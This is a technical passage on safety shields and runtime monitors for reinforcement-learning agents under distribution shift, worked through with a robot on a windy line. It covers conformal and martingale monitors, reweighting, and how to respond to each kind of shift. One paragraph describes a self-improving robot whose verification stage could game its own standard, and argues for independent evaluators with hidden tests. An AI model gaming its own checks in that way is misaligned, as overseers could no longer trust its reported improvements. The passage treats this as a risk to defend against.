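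They also tested a detector for unfamiliar state-action pairs and added its score to the prediction score with equal weight. The average AUC barely changed, at 0.957. The two scores are more useful for diagnosis when kept separate, because their sum doesn't show which one rose. If prediction errors grow for familiar pairs, the transition law has probably changed, but if they grow only for unfamiliar pairs, the cause could be either a changed transition law or the unfamiliarity itself.

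### Reweighting the old errors

The WATCH method of Prinster and colleagues turns this idea into a statistical test. It starts from conformal p-values, which rank each new record among the old ones by a score v that measures how badly the model predicted the record. A new record's p-value is the share of all scores, including its own, that are larger, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

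A bettor can then bet that new records will be predicted unusually badly. One of the bets in WATCH multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 if the p-values are evenly spread. The bettor's wealth is then a conformal test martingale, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With this bet, the wealth takes at least 12 records to reach 100, however large the change.

In this basic form, the test raises an alarm for any change in the data, including a harmless one. WATCH therefore applies Shimodaira's weights to the old records. Each record's weight is the frequency of its input in the new data divided by the frequency of that input in the old data. For a transition model, the input is the state and action. The p-value becomes the weighted share of larger scores, with the weights scaled to add up to 1. The frequencies are unknown, so the program estimates their ratio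 with a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones.

Suppose the wind has always blown in cells 4 and 5, but this time the recordings include those cells. Of 1,000 recorded attempts to step left, 900 came from cells 1 to 3, where 225 slipped, and 100 came from cells 4 and 5, where 45 slipped. The overall slip rate is 27%. A new policy makes half of its attempts in cells 4 and 5, so its slip rate is 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 45% = 35%. An unweighted test would eventually raise an alarm.

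The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for the calm cells and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the windy ones. The reweighted old data then has a slip rate of 35%, the same as the new data, so there is no reason for an alarm. If the wind now also rose in cells 1 to 3, the new slip rate would be 45%, while the reweighted old data would still give 35%. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because a few old records now carry much of the weight. The 1,000 records are only about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones.

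WATCH runs this reweighted monitor alongside a monitor that uses only the inputs. An alarm from the input monitor starts the reweighting, and the combination of alarms gives the diagnosis:

| Input monitor | Reweighted error monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| alarm | no alarm | mild covariate shift, which reweighting corrects |
| alarm | alarm | extreme covariate shift |
| no alarm | alarm | concept shift |

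In tests on data from a survey of medical expenses, WATCH correctly identified one example of each kind of change. With a limit of 1% on false alarms, it needed 115.8 records on average to detect a concept shift, while a rival method that tracks how often the prediction intervals miss the true value needed 536.6. On two other datasets, WATCH was between three and five times as fast as the rival. The speed comes from the conformal test rather than the weights, since the unweighted version took 114.8 records on the medical data. The weights reduce unnecessary alarms. When the patients changed in a way that made the prediction intervals more reliable, the unweighted test still raised an alarm and WATCH did not.

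An alarm from the reweighted monitor can also mean that the weights are wrong. In one synthetic example, the monitor raised an alarm because a simple classifier could not distinguish the old inputs from the new ones. A neural network estimated the weights well enough to avoid the alarm.

On the robot's line, WATCH would correctly diagnose story A as extreme covariate shift. The old data contains nothing from cells 4 and 5, so no weights can make it resemble the new data, and both monitors raise an alarm. The robot has also moved to new cells in story B, so both monitors raise an alarm and WATCH gives the same diagnosis, which is wrong, or at least incomplete, because it leaves out the wind.

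In a control loop, the outcome of one step is part of the input for the next, so a dynamics change can set off the input monitor even if the policy stays the same, as the wind would in the earlier example with a rail at the edge. Diagnosing concept shift works well in a hospital because a new microbe changes a patient's risk of sepsis but not the patient's age. In a control loop, an alarm from the error monitor alone is still good evidence of a dynamics change, but if both monitors raise an alarm, the cause is uncertain.

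### When each record depends on the last

Prinster and colleagues later corrected their central theorem. In earlier versions of the paper, they claimed that, with the right weights, the p-values are independent of each other for any distribution of the data. The corrected version gives a counterexample with three values. The first two are fair coin tosses. If they differ, the third value repeats the second, and if they match, the third is another fair toss. Each p-value is uniformly distributed on its own, but a low second p-value makes a low third one more likely. A bettor who knows this gains 8.3% on average in the rounds where the second p-value is below one half, even though the null hypothesis is true, so the false-alarm bound no longer holds.

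The corrected theorem therefore requires bag sufficiency, which means that once the collection of past records is known, their order carries no further information about the next record. Prinster and colleagues note that this is trivially true in their own setting, where the records are independent, so the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

The order of the visits does matter for a robot. Suppose a monitor records only the cells the robot visits. Starting from cell 3, the robot might visit cells 3, 2, 3 and 4, or cells 3, 4, 3 and 2. Both paths visit the same cells equally often, but the next cell is 3 or 5 after the first path and 1 or 3 after the second. The input monitor's guarantee therefore doesn't hold along a trajectory. The monitor could raise an alarm only because a robot in cell 4 tends to stay near cell 4 for a while.

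The reweighted monitor has the same problem, since its weights assume independent records. A smaller problem arises even with independent records, because once the reweighting starts, the program compares all new records with the same fixed set of old ones. This makes the p-values depend on each other, and the theorem directly covers only the first p-value. Prinster and colleagues suggest drawing a fresh set of old records for every comparison, or assuming the old set is so large that its errors don't matter.

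One way to handle the dependence within a trajectory is to compare each observation only with earlier ones of the same kind. Vovk does this for handwritten characters by ranking each image only among earlier images with the same label. The letters of an English text are far from independent, since a u nearly always follows a q, but the different examples of the letter "a" may still be interchangeable. On the line, the state and action can replace the label. The visited cells depend on each other, but the outcomes of repeated attempts to step left from cell 3 are independent draws from one distribution as long as the transition law stays the same.

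Vovk's method also splits the evidence by type of change. In 9,298 images of handwritten digits, his comparison within each digit multiplied the bettor's wealth by about 10¹⁰, so the same digits had begun to look different. A separate monitor, which tracked only changes in the mix of digits, multiplied the wealth by more than 10¹⁸. Multiplying the two results gives a valid test of whether anything has changed.

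This product isn't valid on the line, because the result of one step determines the next cell, whereas the shape of a handwritten "a" doesn't determine the next letter. The designer can instead run a separate monitor for each of the ten state-action pairs and split the 5% false-alarm limit evenly among them. The wealth needed for an alarm then rises from 20 to 200, which lengthens the delay by roughly three quarters.

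Such monitors test whether a step succeeds as often as it used to, whereas the betting monitor tests whether the interval model was right. In story A, every attempt in cells 4 and 5 took place in the wind, so the success rate there is constant and the monitors should not raise an alarm. In story B, the monitor for cell 3 compares calm attempts with windy ones and will raise an alarm, but only if the robot goes back to cell 3.

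### One monitor for each expected fault

Another way around the dependence is to treat a whole run as a single record. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) do this in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, using a simulated aircraft that follows a runway's centre line by camera. They place one monitor on the camera images and another on the outputs, such as the estimated distance from the centre line. A worn sensor should mainly affect the images, while a new airport should also affect the aircraft's path and therefore the outputs.

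In each monitor, a neural network predicts which of two samples is newer. If nothing has changed, it is right half the time. A correct prediction multiplies the wealth by 1.46, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. The alarm is raised when the wealth reaches 100, which takes at least 13 correct predictions. With noise added to the images, the alarm came after 14.9 samples on average, compared with 38.1 for a conformal method taken from Vovk. For a new airport, the averages were 21.7 and 62.8. Neither method raised a false alarm in 100 trials.

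Hindy and colleagues repeated the test on a real robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table. The alarm took 23.5 samples to detect added image noise and 18.2 to detect a new starting position, while the conformal method took 31.9 and 58.3.

The diagnosis depends on which monitor raises its alarm first, because both usually do eventually. In one experiment with sensor noise, the sensor monitor took 15.5 samples and the environment monitor took 26.2. At the new airport, the sensor monitor took 22.7 and the environment monitor took 16.4. The correct monitor was first in every trial of these two faults. A change in brightness had its own monitor, which was first in 89% of trials; the sensor monitor was first in the rest.

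A correct diagnosis mattered because only one of the two fixes substantially reduced the error. The aircraft's mean squared error rose from 0.17 to 0.77 at the new airport. Retraining with more weight on recent data reduced it to 0.23, but replacing the sensor left it at 0.76.

This method suits a designer who has a short list of likely faults and knows where in the system each would appear first. But it doesn't distinguish covariate shift from dynamics change. According to the appendix, the faults do not fit cleanly into the standard categories, and neither experiment changes how the aircraft or the floating robot responds to a command.

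### The difference between two classifiers

A pair of classifiers can isolate the transition law more directly. Mix equal numbers of old and new records, and train both classifiers to estimate the probability that a record is new. One of them gets only the state and action, (s,a), while the other also gets the next state, (s,a,s'). Since the share of a transition in the records is d(s,a) · P(s'|s,a), their log-odds are

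from (s,a): ln [ d_new(s,a) / d_old(s,a) ]

from (s,a,s'): ln [ d_new(s,a) / d_old(s,a) ] + ln [ P_new(s'|s,a) / P_old(s'|s,a) ]

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the state-action distribution and leaves only the change in the transition law. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Asawa and colleagues, 2020) adds this difference to the reward when training agents in an imperfect simulator, so that they learn to avoid transitions that are more likely in the simulator than in reality.

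In an earlier example, the share of records that were slips from cell 2 rose from 5% to 9%. Whatever caused the rise, the classifier that uses the next state gives a 64% probability (9/14) that such a slip is new. If the robot tried the move more often (on 36% of its steps instead of 20%), the classifier without the next state also gives 64% (36/56), so the two classifiers' log-odds are the same. If the robot tried the move as often as before but slipped more, the classifier without the next state gives 50%. The log-odds then differ by ln 1.8 = 0.59, which is the log of the ratio of the new slip rate to the old one, ln (0.45/0.25).

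Unlike the monitors above, this comparison has no built-in limit on false alarms. Both classifiers are estimates, so a difference of 0.59 could come from their errors. The comparison also fails where there are no old records. For a step in cell 4, both classifiers should be certain that the record is new, which makes both log-odds infinite and their difference undefined. Real neural networks would still produce two finite numbers, and the difference between them would look like a measurement of the wind.

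### Going back to a familiar cell

All of these methods need new records from places that the old data covers. If the robot's work doesn't provide any, the robot can go back to cell 3 and repeat an action from the old data. A step left from there still succeeds 75% of the time in story A, but 55% of the time in story B.

If the designer fixes the number of attempts in advance, about 60 are enough to limit both kinds of error to roughly 5%, with 40 or more successes counting as calm. Keeping a running likelihood ratio is quicker. Each success multiplies the ratio in favour of story A by 0.75/0.55 = 1.36, and each slip multiplies it by 0.25/0.45 = 0.56. If the robot stops once the ratio reaches 19 to 1 either way, the test takes a little over 30 attempts on average. Attempts in cells 1 and 2 count just as much, since the old data covers those too.

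This calculation assumes the two rates are known exactly. If the wind might be weaker than the designer thinks, the test takes longer. Distinguishing 0.75 from 0.70 takes more than 400 attempts on average. If the designer knows only that the calm rate lies between 0.65 and 0.85, the test takes about 140 attempts, as it does beside the drop.

The test can also be dangerous. In story B, a robot that starts in cell 3 and keeps stepping left will more likely than not go over the edge within 30 steps, either by slipping three cells in a row or more gradually. To prevent this, someone has to put the robot back whenever it slips into cell 4, as the engineer did during the original recordings, or run the test farther from the drop.

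But the robot first has to get back to cell 3. If it keeps stepping left in the wind, it has a 27% chance of falling on the way from cell 4 and a 60% chance from cell 5. These figures are the same in stories A and B because the robot crosses the same windy cells in both. If nobody can lift the robot out, the information may not be worth the risk, and the shield will have to act without knowing the cause. Checking cell 3 on the way out, before the robot goes near the drop, is much safer.

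If the wind in story B drops while the robot is on its way back, the success rate in cell 3 will be 75% and the result will wrongly point to story A. Repeated trips between cells 3 and 4 would reduce this risk, but each trip back carries the same danger of falling.

### Cases that no test can decide

Even a perfectly executed test can rule out only some explanations. A success rate of 75% in cell 3 rules out story B but not story C, in which the wind rose yesterday only in cells 4 and 5.

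A success rate of 55% in cell 3 shows that the transition law has changed there, but not that the same change explains the errors beside the drop. The wind may always have blown in cells 4 and 5 and have now spread to the rest of the line. In that case, covariate shift and dynamics change have both happened, and each accounts for some of the errors. This history and story B would produce the same success rates in every cell today and the same old records, which cover only cells 1 to 3. If this history is true, a designer who assumes that the wind rose everywhere at once might wrongly expect cells 4 and 5 to become calm when it dies down.

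A change can also affect only cells that the robot no longer visits. If the wind rose yesterday only in cell 2 and the robot now works in cells 4 and 5, its new records are the same as they would have been in calm air. The shield keeps using a success rate of 0.75 for cell 2, and nothing can correct that rate until the robot goes back there.

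## What should the system do in each case?

Suppose an alarm has gone off beside the drop, and nobody knows yet whether the wind has always blown there (story A) or rose yesterday along the whole line (story B). The designer has 1,000 old records of steps to the left, all from cells 1 to 3, with a slip rate of 0.25. There are also 100 new records from cells 4 and 5, with a slip rate of 0.45. The simplest response is to add the new records to the old ones and refit the single slip rate for the whole line:

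(250 + 45) / 1,100 = 0.268

This estimate is far too low for cells 4 and 5, and the robot needs 1,000 new attempts to raise it even to 0.35.

The slip rate beside the drop is now 0.45 in both cases, so the designer should use only the new records there and not pool them with the old ones. The cause matters only for deciding what to do with the old records from cells 1 to 3.

To see what a wrong choice costs, suppose an engineer needs three steps' time to reach a robot in trouble. The designer lets the robot work in a cell only if a robot that keeps stepping left from there has at most an 8% chance of falling within three steps. Cells 1 and 2 always qualify, because the drop is too far away. In calm air, cells 3 and 4 qualify too. After the alarm, the result depends on what the designer does with the records:

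| Response | Slip rate, cells 1 to 3 | Slip rate, cells 4 and 5 | Risk from cell 3 | Risk from cell 4 | Cells allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all records | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.019 | 0.072 | 1 to 4 |
| Keep the old records for cells 1 to 3 only | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.051 | 0.203 | 1 to 3 |
| Discard the old records | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.091 | 0.203 | 1 and 2 |

The designer gets the true risks by keeping the old records for cells 1 to 3 in story A and discarding them in story B. Discarding them in story A loses 1,000 valid records and keeps the robot out of cell 3, where it could have worked within the limit. If the designer keeps them in story B, the robot goes on working in cell 3 at a risk of 9.1%, although the model's estimate is 5.1%. Pooling is worse than either, because it allows the robot into cell 4, where the true risk is 20%. About 200 new attempts would correct that, but in story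 B it would take almost 9,500 for the pooled estimate to rule out cell 3.

These are single-value estimates. With Hoeffding margins, 100 new attempts are too few for a cautious shield to allow cell 3 in either story. If the designer keeps using the old records for cells 1 to 3, about 770 attempts beside the drop are enough to allow cell 3 again. If the designer has thrown those records away, the robot also has to collect new records from cells 1 to 3.

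### After a covariate shift

When only the policy has changed, the model is as accurate as before where it has data, so the system should first keep the agent there. An interval model with separate intervals for each cell does this by itself, but a model that fills gaps with values from elsewhere needs a familiarity detector.

Reweighting the old data is no substitute, because the slip rate is 0.25 in each of cells 1 to 3 and any weighted average of their records will be about 0.25, not 0.45. A few records from cells 4 and 5 would help only a little. If three of the 1,000 records had come from those cells, and the new policy made half of its attempts there, those three would carry half the total weight, and the 1,000 records would be about as informative as 12 equally weighted ones.

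The robot therefore has to collect new data, which it can do one cell at a time. A single step from cell 4 can't reach the drop, so the robot can practise there safely if an engineer stands by to lift it out of cell 5. Practising in cell 5 requires a rail. This is slower than Ross and Bagnell's method, which takes half of each round's data from the current policy, but it doesn't require letting the robot fall. The designer also has to give the cells beside the drop their own slip rate in the model.

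More data doesn't always enlarge the region where the agent can work. If cells 4 and 5 share one slip rate, about 110 attempts in the wind are enough to show that cell 4 exceeds its 8% limit even in the best case in the interval. The shield was already keeping the robot out of cell 4, but only because there was too little data. Now the designer knows the cell is dangerous and can stop spending time on it.

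### After a dynamics change

A dynamics change undermines the guarantee even in cells with thousands of records. The designer has to suspend the guarantee wherever the change may apply, which depends on the likely mechanism. A loose floor tile affects one cell, a worn motor may affect every step to the left, and a wind may affect the whole line. If nobody knows the mechanism, the designer has to suspend the guarantee everywhere.

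Old records then need less weight or none. If a weather log shows when the wind rose, the designer can drop everything before that time. Otherwise, a common compromise is to use only the most recent records for each action. With the earlier limit of 15% over two steps and a window of 300 attempts, about 56 windy attempts from each of cells 4 and 5 bring the worst-case risk back above the limit. With 10,000 calm attempts per cell and no window, it took about 17,000 windy attempts.

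The drawback is that the margin never falls below 0.10, however long the air stays calm. Also, while the window contains both calm and windy attempts, the interval estimates their average slip rate rather than today's. A shorter window drops the calm records sooner but has a wider margin.

After re-estimating the transition law, the designer has to recompute the shield, because the violation probabilities all depend on that law. With the original limit of 20% over three steps, the shield allowed both actions in cell 4. In the wind, the risk of stepping left from cell 4 rises from 0.063 to 0.203 and the risk of stepping right rises from 0.188 to 0.428, so both now exceed the limit. Stepping right from cell 3 is still allowed, at 0.192. The new shield can therefore let the robot enter cell 4, where it has to hand control to the backup policy. It now has to do this in two cells instead of one.

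### Is the backup policy still safe?

The backup policy may not always work, because the designer verified it on the same model as everything else. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) makes this dependence on the model explicit. Its system trains a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. It allows an action only if taking it and then following the backup policy keeps the risk under an allowance for that step. If the total allowed risk is 10% over 100 steps, for example, each step could have an allowance of 0.1%.

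Their first theorem bounds the risk of the whole run if the backup policy is safe enough from every starting state and the shield checks each action correctly. A dynamics change can break both conditions. One version of the system learns the risks directly from experience, without a transition model, but experience from before the change is as out of date as a transition model learned then.

The backup policy can fail in two ways. In the wind, stepping left is still the safest move from every cell, so the robot has the right backup policy, but the old model underestimates the risk. It puts the risk of falling within three steps from cell 5 at 0.30, when the actual risk is 0.56. The robot should have stayed farther from the drop.

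A different change can make the backup policy itself wrong. Suppose a mechanic reverses the motor's wires, so that the command "left" moves the robot right 75% of the time. The backup policy now drives the robot toward the drop, and the risk from cell 5 is 0.89. Here the shield is worse than no shield, because it blocks the command "right", which would reduce the risk to 0.30. The shield still relies on the old model, in which "right" is the dangerous command.

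After a pure covariate shift, the backup policy remains valid wherever the designer verified it on good data, so returning to the covered region is a sensible plan if the robot can get there. After a dynamics change, the backup policy may fail even in that region, so it is much better to use a fallback that doesn't depend on the suspect transition probabilities, such as having an engineer lift the robot off the line.

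Failing that, the robot can test its backup policy far from the drop before relying on it. On average, it needs about six attempts in cells 1 and 2 to tell reversed wires from normal ones at odds of 19 to 1, and about 30 to tell the wind from calm air.

The Gaussian-process shield described earlier tolerates disturbances up to a known size, and Alshiekh and colleagues' absolute shields remain valid after any change that adds no new outcomes.

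### Learning one hidden value for the whole environment

The adaptive shield of Kwon and colleagues re-estimates the dynamics while the robot is running. Before deployment, they train several neural networks g_1, …, g_k on recordings from environments with different friction, mass, gravity and so on. The prediction of the next state is a weighted sum of their outputs:

ŝ' = b_1 · g_1(s,a) + … + b_k · g_k(s,a)

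At run time the networks stay fixed, and the system fits only the weights b to observed transitions by least squares. This is fast because there are few weights. The policy also takes these weights as input, so it can adapt without retraining.

When the robot is close to a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each. Each action's safety score is the predicted distance from danger minus a margin that depends on recent prediction errors. The shield picks at random among the best-scoring actions that pass. If none passes, it takes the action with the best score. This avoids a separate backup policy that could go out of date, but leaves the shield with no fallback when the predictions are poor. Since the margin is the same for every candidate, increasing it can make them all fail but can't change which one scores best.

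On the line, the equivalent would be a single number for wind strength. Steps in cells 1 and 2 would then update the prediction for cell 5, which is what the robot needs in story B. In story A, calm steps in cell 2 would wrongly lower the model's estimate of the wind in cell 5, and windy steps in cell 5 would wrongly raise its estimate for the rest of the line. To avoid these errors, some training environments would need to have wind only beside the drop.

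Kwon and colleagues assume that the hidden values stay fixed within an episode, so their setting excludes a wind that rises halfway through. The first 100 steps of each episode also run without the error margin, because the system is still collecting the errors it needs to set one. A robot that stepped left from cell 4 in the wind would fall after about 30 steps on average, so it would have to spend those first 100 steps far from the drop.

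Their theorem says that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

δ + ε̄ · (1 − δ)

where δ is the accepted rate of prediction errors larger than the margin and ε̄ is the share of steps on which no action passes. With δ = 0.02, their setting, and no passing action on 10% of steps, the bound is 0.118. The theorem assumes that the margin achieves the 2% rate, and the bound is useful only if the robot rarely runs out of acceptable actions.

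The method was tested on two simulated robots with four tasks each. In training, the physical parameters were multiplied by factors between 0.3 and 1.7. The final test used factors of 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5 and added obstacles. Combined with a training penalty for risky actions, the shield gave a better balance of reward and violations than six rival methods, even though the rivals were given the true parameters. Episodes took 5% to 45% longer to run than with the unshielded algorithm.

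The shield improves safety less consistently in Kwon and colleagues' more detailed training results. With 50 candidate actions per step, the violation rate was lower than the unshielded algorithm's on seven of the eight tasks, but with 20 candidates it was lower on only two. They attribute this partly to large prediction errors, which can make an unsafe action score well. Each setting had only three training runs, so some of the variation is probably due to chance.

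### Letting each interval follow its own data

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, take the opposite approach and keep a separate interval for every transition. Each interval has a strength n, the number of past attempts it counts for. After N new attempts with k slips, the upper end of the slip interval becomes

new upper end = (n · old upper end + k) / (n + N)

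and the lower end changes in the same way. Each interval actually has two strengths, a higher one for new data that agree with the interval and a lower one for data that conflict with it, so that conflicting data move it faster. Both normally grow with every attempt. If the environment may change, Suilen and colleagues cap them, so the old data never count for more than a fixed number of attempts.

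With their starting values, the slip probability for a step left from one cell has an interval from almost 0 to almost 1, with strengths of 5 and 10. After one batch of 1,000 attempts in calm conditions, the interval runs from 0.248 to 0.257. Then the wind rises, and the next 100 attempts contain 45 slips. Without a cap on the strengths, the interval moves only to between 0.266 and 0.275, about the same as the estimate from pooling all the attempts. If the strengths are capped at 50 and 100, it moves to between 0.383 and 0.386.

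The capped interval moves most of the way to 0.45 but is far too narrow to support a safety guarantee. Even if the air stayed calm, the interval after one batch of 1,000 attempts would contain the true rate only about 28% of the time. Suilen and colleagues say that conflicting data can widen an interval again. This can happen under their published formula when an action has three or more possible outcomes. With only two outcomes, as on the line, both ends of the interval use the lower strength, and the interval moves toward the new data and narrows.

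Suilen and colleagues mainly tested a changing environment on a chain of 30 states, where the goal is to reach the end in as few steps as possible. One action moves the agent to the next state with probability 0.95 and otherwise sends it back to the start. A second action has these probabilities reversed, and a third has an even chance of either. After 100 to 100,000 runs, they swapped the probabilities so that the best action became the worst, much as in the example of the robot with reversed wires.

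Of the three methods they compared, only theirs found the best policy both before and after the swap. It recovered faster with a lower cap, and the agent also needed to try other actions at random, especially in the chain. They repeated each experiment 100 times. They left out Hoeffding intervals, whose guarantee requires a fixed distribution. In this test they measured how well the policy performed, not whether a shield built on the intervals would have kept a robot safe.

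With separate intervals, the method responds correctly to story A. The cells beside the drop start with wide intervals, and the old records for cells 1 to 3 stay in use. In story B, it responds correctly only where the robot goes. After the robot has spent a week beside the drop, the interval for cell 3 still reflects the calm before the wind rose, so the designer would wrongly allow the robot to work there. Kwon and colleagues' method would have updated cell 3 without a visit. Each method has a built-in assumption about how far a change extends, and neither checks it for places the robot hasn't revisited.

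### Keeping several explanations at once

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) keep a set of candidate models rather than committing to one. Each model consists of differential equations for the environment, a control program and a computer-checked proof that the program is safe in that environment. They build the set with verification-preserving model updates, which change a model and its proof together. For example, one update adds a disturbance to the equations and adjusts the controller and the proof to allow for it. Another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle.

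While running, the system takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model, and it removes any model that an observed transition contradicts. It can also favour safe actions whose outcome would rule out a model, because removing models loosens the restrictions on its actions. The paper's main theorem is that the system never enters an unsafe state if one of the models in the starting set is accurate.

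In a simulated cruise control test, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. The factor differed in each of 1,000 episodes but stayed constant within an episode. The system had no safety violations, while an earlier method that starts from a single model had 204 crashes and earned less reward. The result agrees with the theorem, but the theorem's main condition held by design, because the system's set of models included an accurate one.

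For the robot, the set could contain one model with wind only beside the drop and another with wind along the whole line. Only cells 1 and 2 are acceptable under both models, so the robot would work there until it had ruled out one model. A single slip can't do that, because slips are possible under both. The designer would need a statistical rule, such as requiring the earlier odds of 19 to 1, and the safety guarantee would have to allow for the chance of ruling out the correct model.

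Removal is also permanent, which is a problem if the environment changes later. On a calm morning, the robot rules out the model with wind everywhere. If that wind rises in the afternoon, the accurate model is no longer in the set. The new observations may then contradict the remaining models too, until none are left. In the published algorithm, an action is available if every remaining model classes it as safe. With no models left, this is trivially true of all actions, so the shield would stop blocking anything. The theorem excludes this case by assumption, but a designer should have the robot stop if the set is empty.

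Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models in one experiment, where a car passes an intersection and then a pedestrian crossing. They require the car to be in a safe starting state for the next task at that point. The same condition would apply to restoring models after an alarm. The robot in cell 2 could safely restore the model with wind everywhere, but the robot in cell 4 could not, because it would already be over the limit in the wind.

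### Widening every interval

A simpler proposal is to skip the diagnosis and widen every interval as soon as something looks wrong. If the designer extends the interval for a successful step left from 0.65–0.85 to 0.55–0.85 in all cells, it contains the true rate in both stories. It would also contain the true rate if the wind had risen yesterday only beside the drop (story C). The worst-case risk from cell 3 becomes 0.45³ = 0.091, so the robot may work only in cells 1 and 2. This restriction is right in story B, but in the other two stories it keeps the robot out of a cell it could have used.

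The protection depends on choosing the right width. If the designer had lowered the bound only to 0.60, the calculated risk from cell 3 would have been 0.064, and in story B the robot would have stayed there at a true risk of 0.091. The new records show that after 100 attempts, the slip rate beside the drop could be as high as 0.62 with the usual margin, so a careful designer would lower the bound to 0.38. This choice still assumes that the wind isn't stronger elsewhere.

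Wider intervals also don't cover new kinds of outcome. Suilen and colleagues, for example, assume that the list of possible transitions stays the same when the environment changes. If gusts began to push the robot two cells at a time, it could fall from cell 2 in two steps, and no change to the existing probabilities would predict that.

If the transition monitor also uses the widened intervals, it can no longer detect a wind that reduces the success rate to 0.55, so it should keep testing the original intervals while the shield uses the wide ones. Widening also makes the shield reject more actions, so the backup policy takes control more often. This can increase the risk if nobody has checked that policy since the alarm.

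Widening the model makes sense as an interim step when the cause is unknown and the wide model still leaves the agent something useful to do. Here the robot can still work in cells 1 and 2, which the old data cover, so its ordinary work there also provides evidence for a diagnosis. An engineer should again stand by, to put the robot back whenever it slips into cell 3.

After about 30 attempts, the designer will usually know whether cells 1 and 2 are still calm. If they are, the designer can restore the old intervals for cells 1 to 3 and use new data to model cells 4 and 5. This is the right response for now in both story A and story C, although in story C the new data will go out of date if the wind drops. If cells 1 and 2 are windy, the designer has to discard the old records. A designer who widened the intervals and kept them wide would not need to find out whether the cells are calm, but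 in story A the robot would permanently lose access to cell 3.

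## How does confusing the two mislead a safety claim?

The robot's designer may support a claim that it is safe to use with a retrained model, a monitor that has raised no alarms, or a test in a modified environment. Such evidence usually concerns either covariate shift or dynamics change, but the claim often covers both.

### "Retraining ended the alarms, so the shield adapts to a changing world"

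In story A, the wind has always blown in cells 4 and 5. When the robot starts to work there, the transition monitor raises an alarm. The designer fits a separate success rate for those two cells, and the alarms stop. The shield now has a better model, but the transition law never changed, so the episode is no evidence of how the shield performs when the law changes.

Alarms can also stop because the monitor has become less sensitive. With 140 attempts from the two cells, the usual margin gives an interval from 0.40 to 0.70 for the success rate. If the wind later strengthened and the success rate fell from 0.55 to 0.45, the risk of two slips in a row would rise from 0.20 to 0.30. The monitor would not raise an alarm, because 0.45 lies inside its new interval.

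*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar problem in robots that update their own software. If a verification stage judged changes to itself, it could learn to satisfy its own standard without the robot getting better. The paper therefore requires an independent evaluator, with tests that the improvement procedure cannot read, train on or modify. If somebody later adds tests, old and new scores no longer measure the same thing, so the evaluator has to retest earlier versions or compare all versions on a fixed subset.

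To support the claim about a changing world, the designer has to run a test in which the dynamics change. For example, a fan over cell 2 could reduce the success rate of a step left from 0.75 to 0.55 while the policy stays the same. The designer would count how many attempts it takes for the alarm to go off and how many for the model's interval to contain 0.55, then switch the fan off and count again. This would support a claim about winds of that strength in a cell with good data, but not about a reversed motor.

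### "The monitor is silent, so the model is valid for the next policy"

Suppose the robot has taken 10,000 steps in cells 1 to 3 without an alarm, and the designer then installs a policy that operates beside the drop. The monitor has never tested the model there, so the lack of alarms doesn't show that the new policy is safe.

The new policy doesn't even have to visit new cells. The score-based monitor that Kurečka and colleagues tested on a windy line, for example, can detect the wind if the robot mostly steps left, but not if the robot chooses each direction half the time. A designer who began by testing the half-and-half policy would see no alarms, even though the model was wrong in every cell.

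The inference also requires that the next policy take the same actions in the same states, about as often. The designer can check this by comparing the state-action distributions of the two policies. For each state-action pair that matters to the new policy, the designer also needs to know how many attempts were monitored and the smallest change that the monitor would probably have detected in that many attempts. If no attempts were monitored for a pair, the new policy needs a supervised trial. In story A, about 140 attempts beside the drop, with an engineer standing by, would typically reveal the wind.

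### "All the inputs are familiar, so the guarantee still holds"

This claim fails in story B, where the robot has plenty of records for every move it proposes, but all of them were made in calm air. The guarantee also requires that the transition law has not changed since the recordings.

Only recent outcomes can support that. Under the earlier 15% limit, the shield needs about 159 new attempts from each of cells 4 and 5 to accept the plan to keep stepping left on new evidence alone. The designer could collect them in cells 1 and 2 instead, where a slip does no harm, but only by assuming that any wind affects all cells equally. The safety claim should then state that assumption. It should also include an expiry date, because today's attempts cannot show that the air will be calm next week.

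### "The shield passed in an altered environment, so it is robust to distribution shift of every kind"

In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) tested a shield in two small gridworlds that differed from those used in training. They added obstacles across the best route in one and kept a gate closed until the third time step in the other. They describe both changes as distribution shift and conclude that their approach is robust to such shifts without more training.

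Dyna-Q estimates the value of each action from real steps and from steps simulated in a learned model. The shielded system therefore has two models, one for planning and one for safety. The planning model comes from training, so it is out of date when the obstacles appear. The safety model, by definition, lists exactly the next states that can follow each state and action in the environment. The shield also receives the set of safe cells at each time step and a working fallback controller.

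The shield presumably receives the new obstacles and the closed gate as cells missing from the safe set, so it doesn't have to discover them through collisions or failed moves. The proof that the robot never violates a constraint is therefore very short, since the shield executes only actions that a correct safety model allows. The absence of collisions in the tests follows from the assumption that the model is correct.

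The experiments do show how well the robot finds a new route with an old planning model. If its usual route is unsafe within the next N steps, the program copies the learned action values for nearby states. It updates the copy by simulating moves with the shield active, and then picks an action from it. These are the numbers of steps taken, divided by the fewest possible and averaged over six starting cells:

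| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q without a shield | collides | collides |
| Shield that only stops the robot | gets stuck | 1.000 |
| Dyna-Q retrained in the new environment | 1.000 | 1.354 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | gets stuck | 1.073 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.058 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.050 |

Looking one step ahead is enough to get around the obstacles without retraining. The stopping shield did best at the gate only because the gate soon opened. Jin and colleagues point out that if the gate stayed closed until the seventh step or later, the robot should go around, but the stopping shield would leave it waiting.

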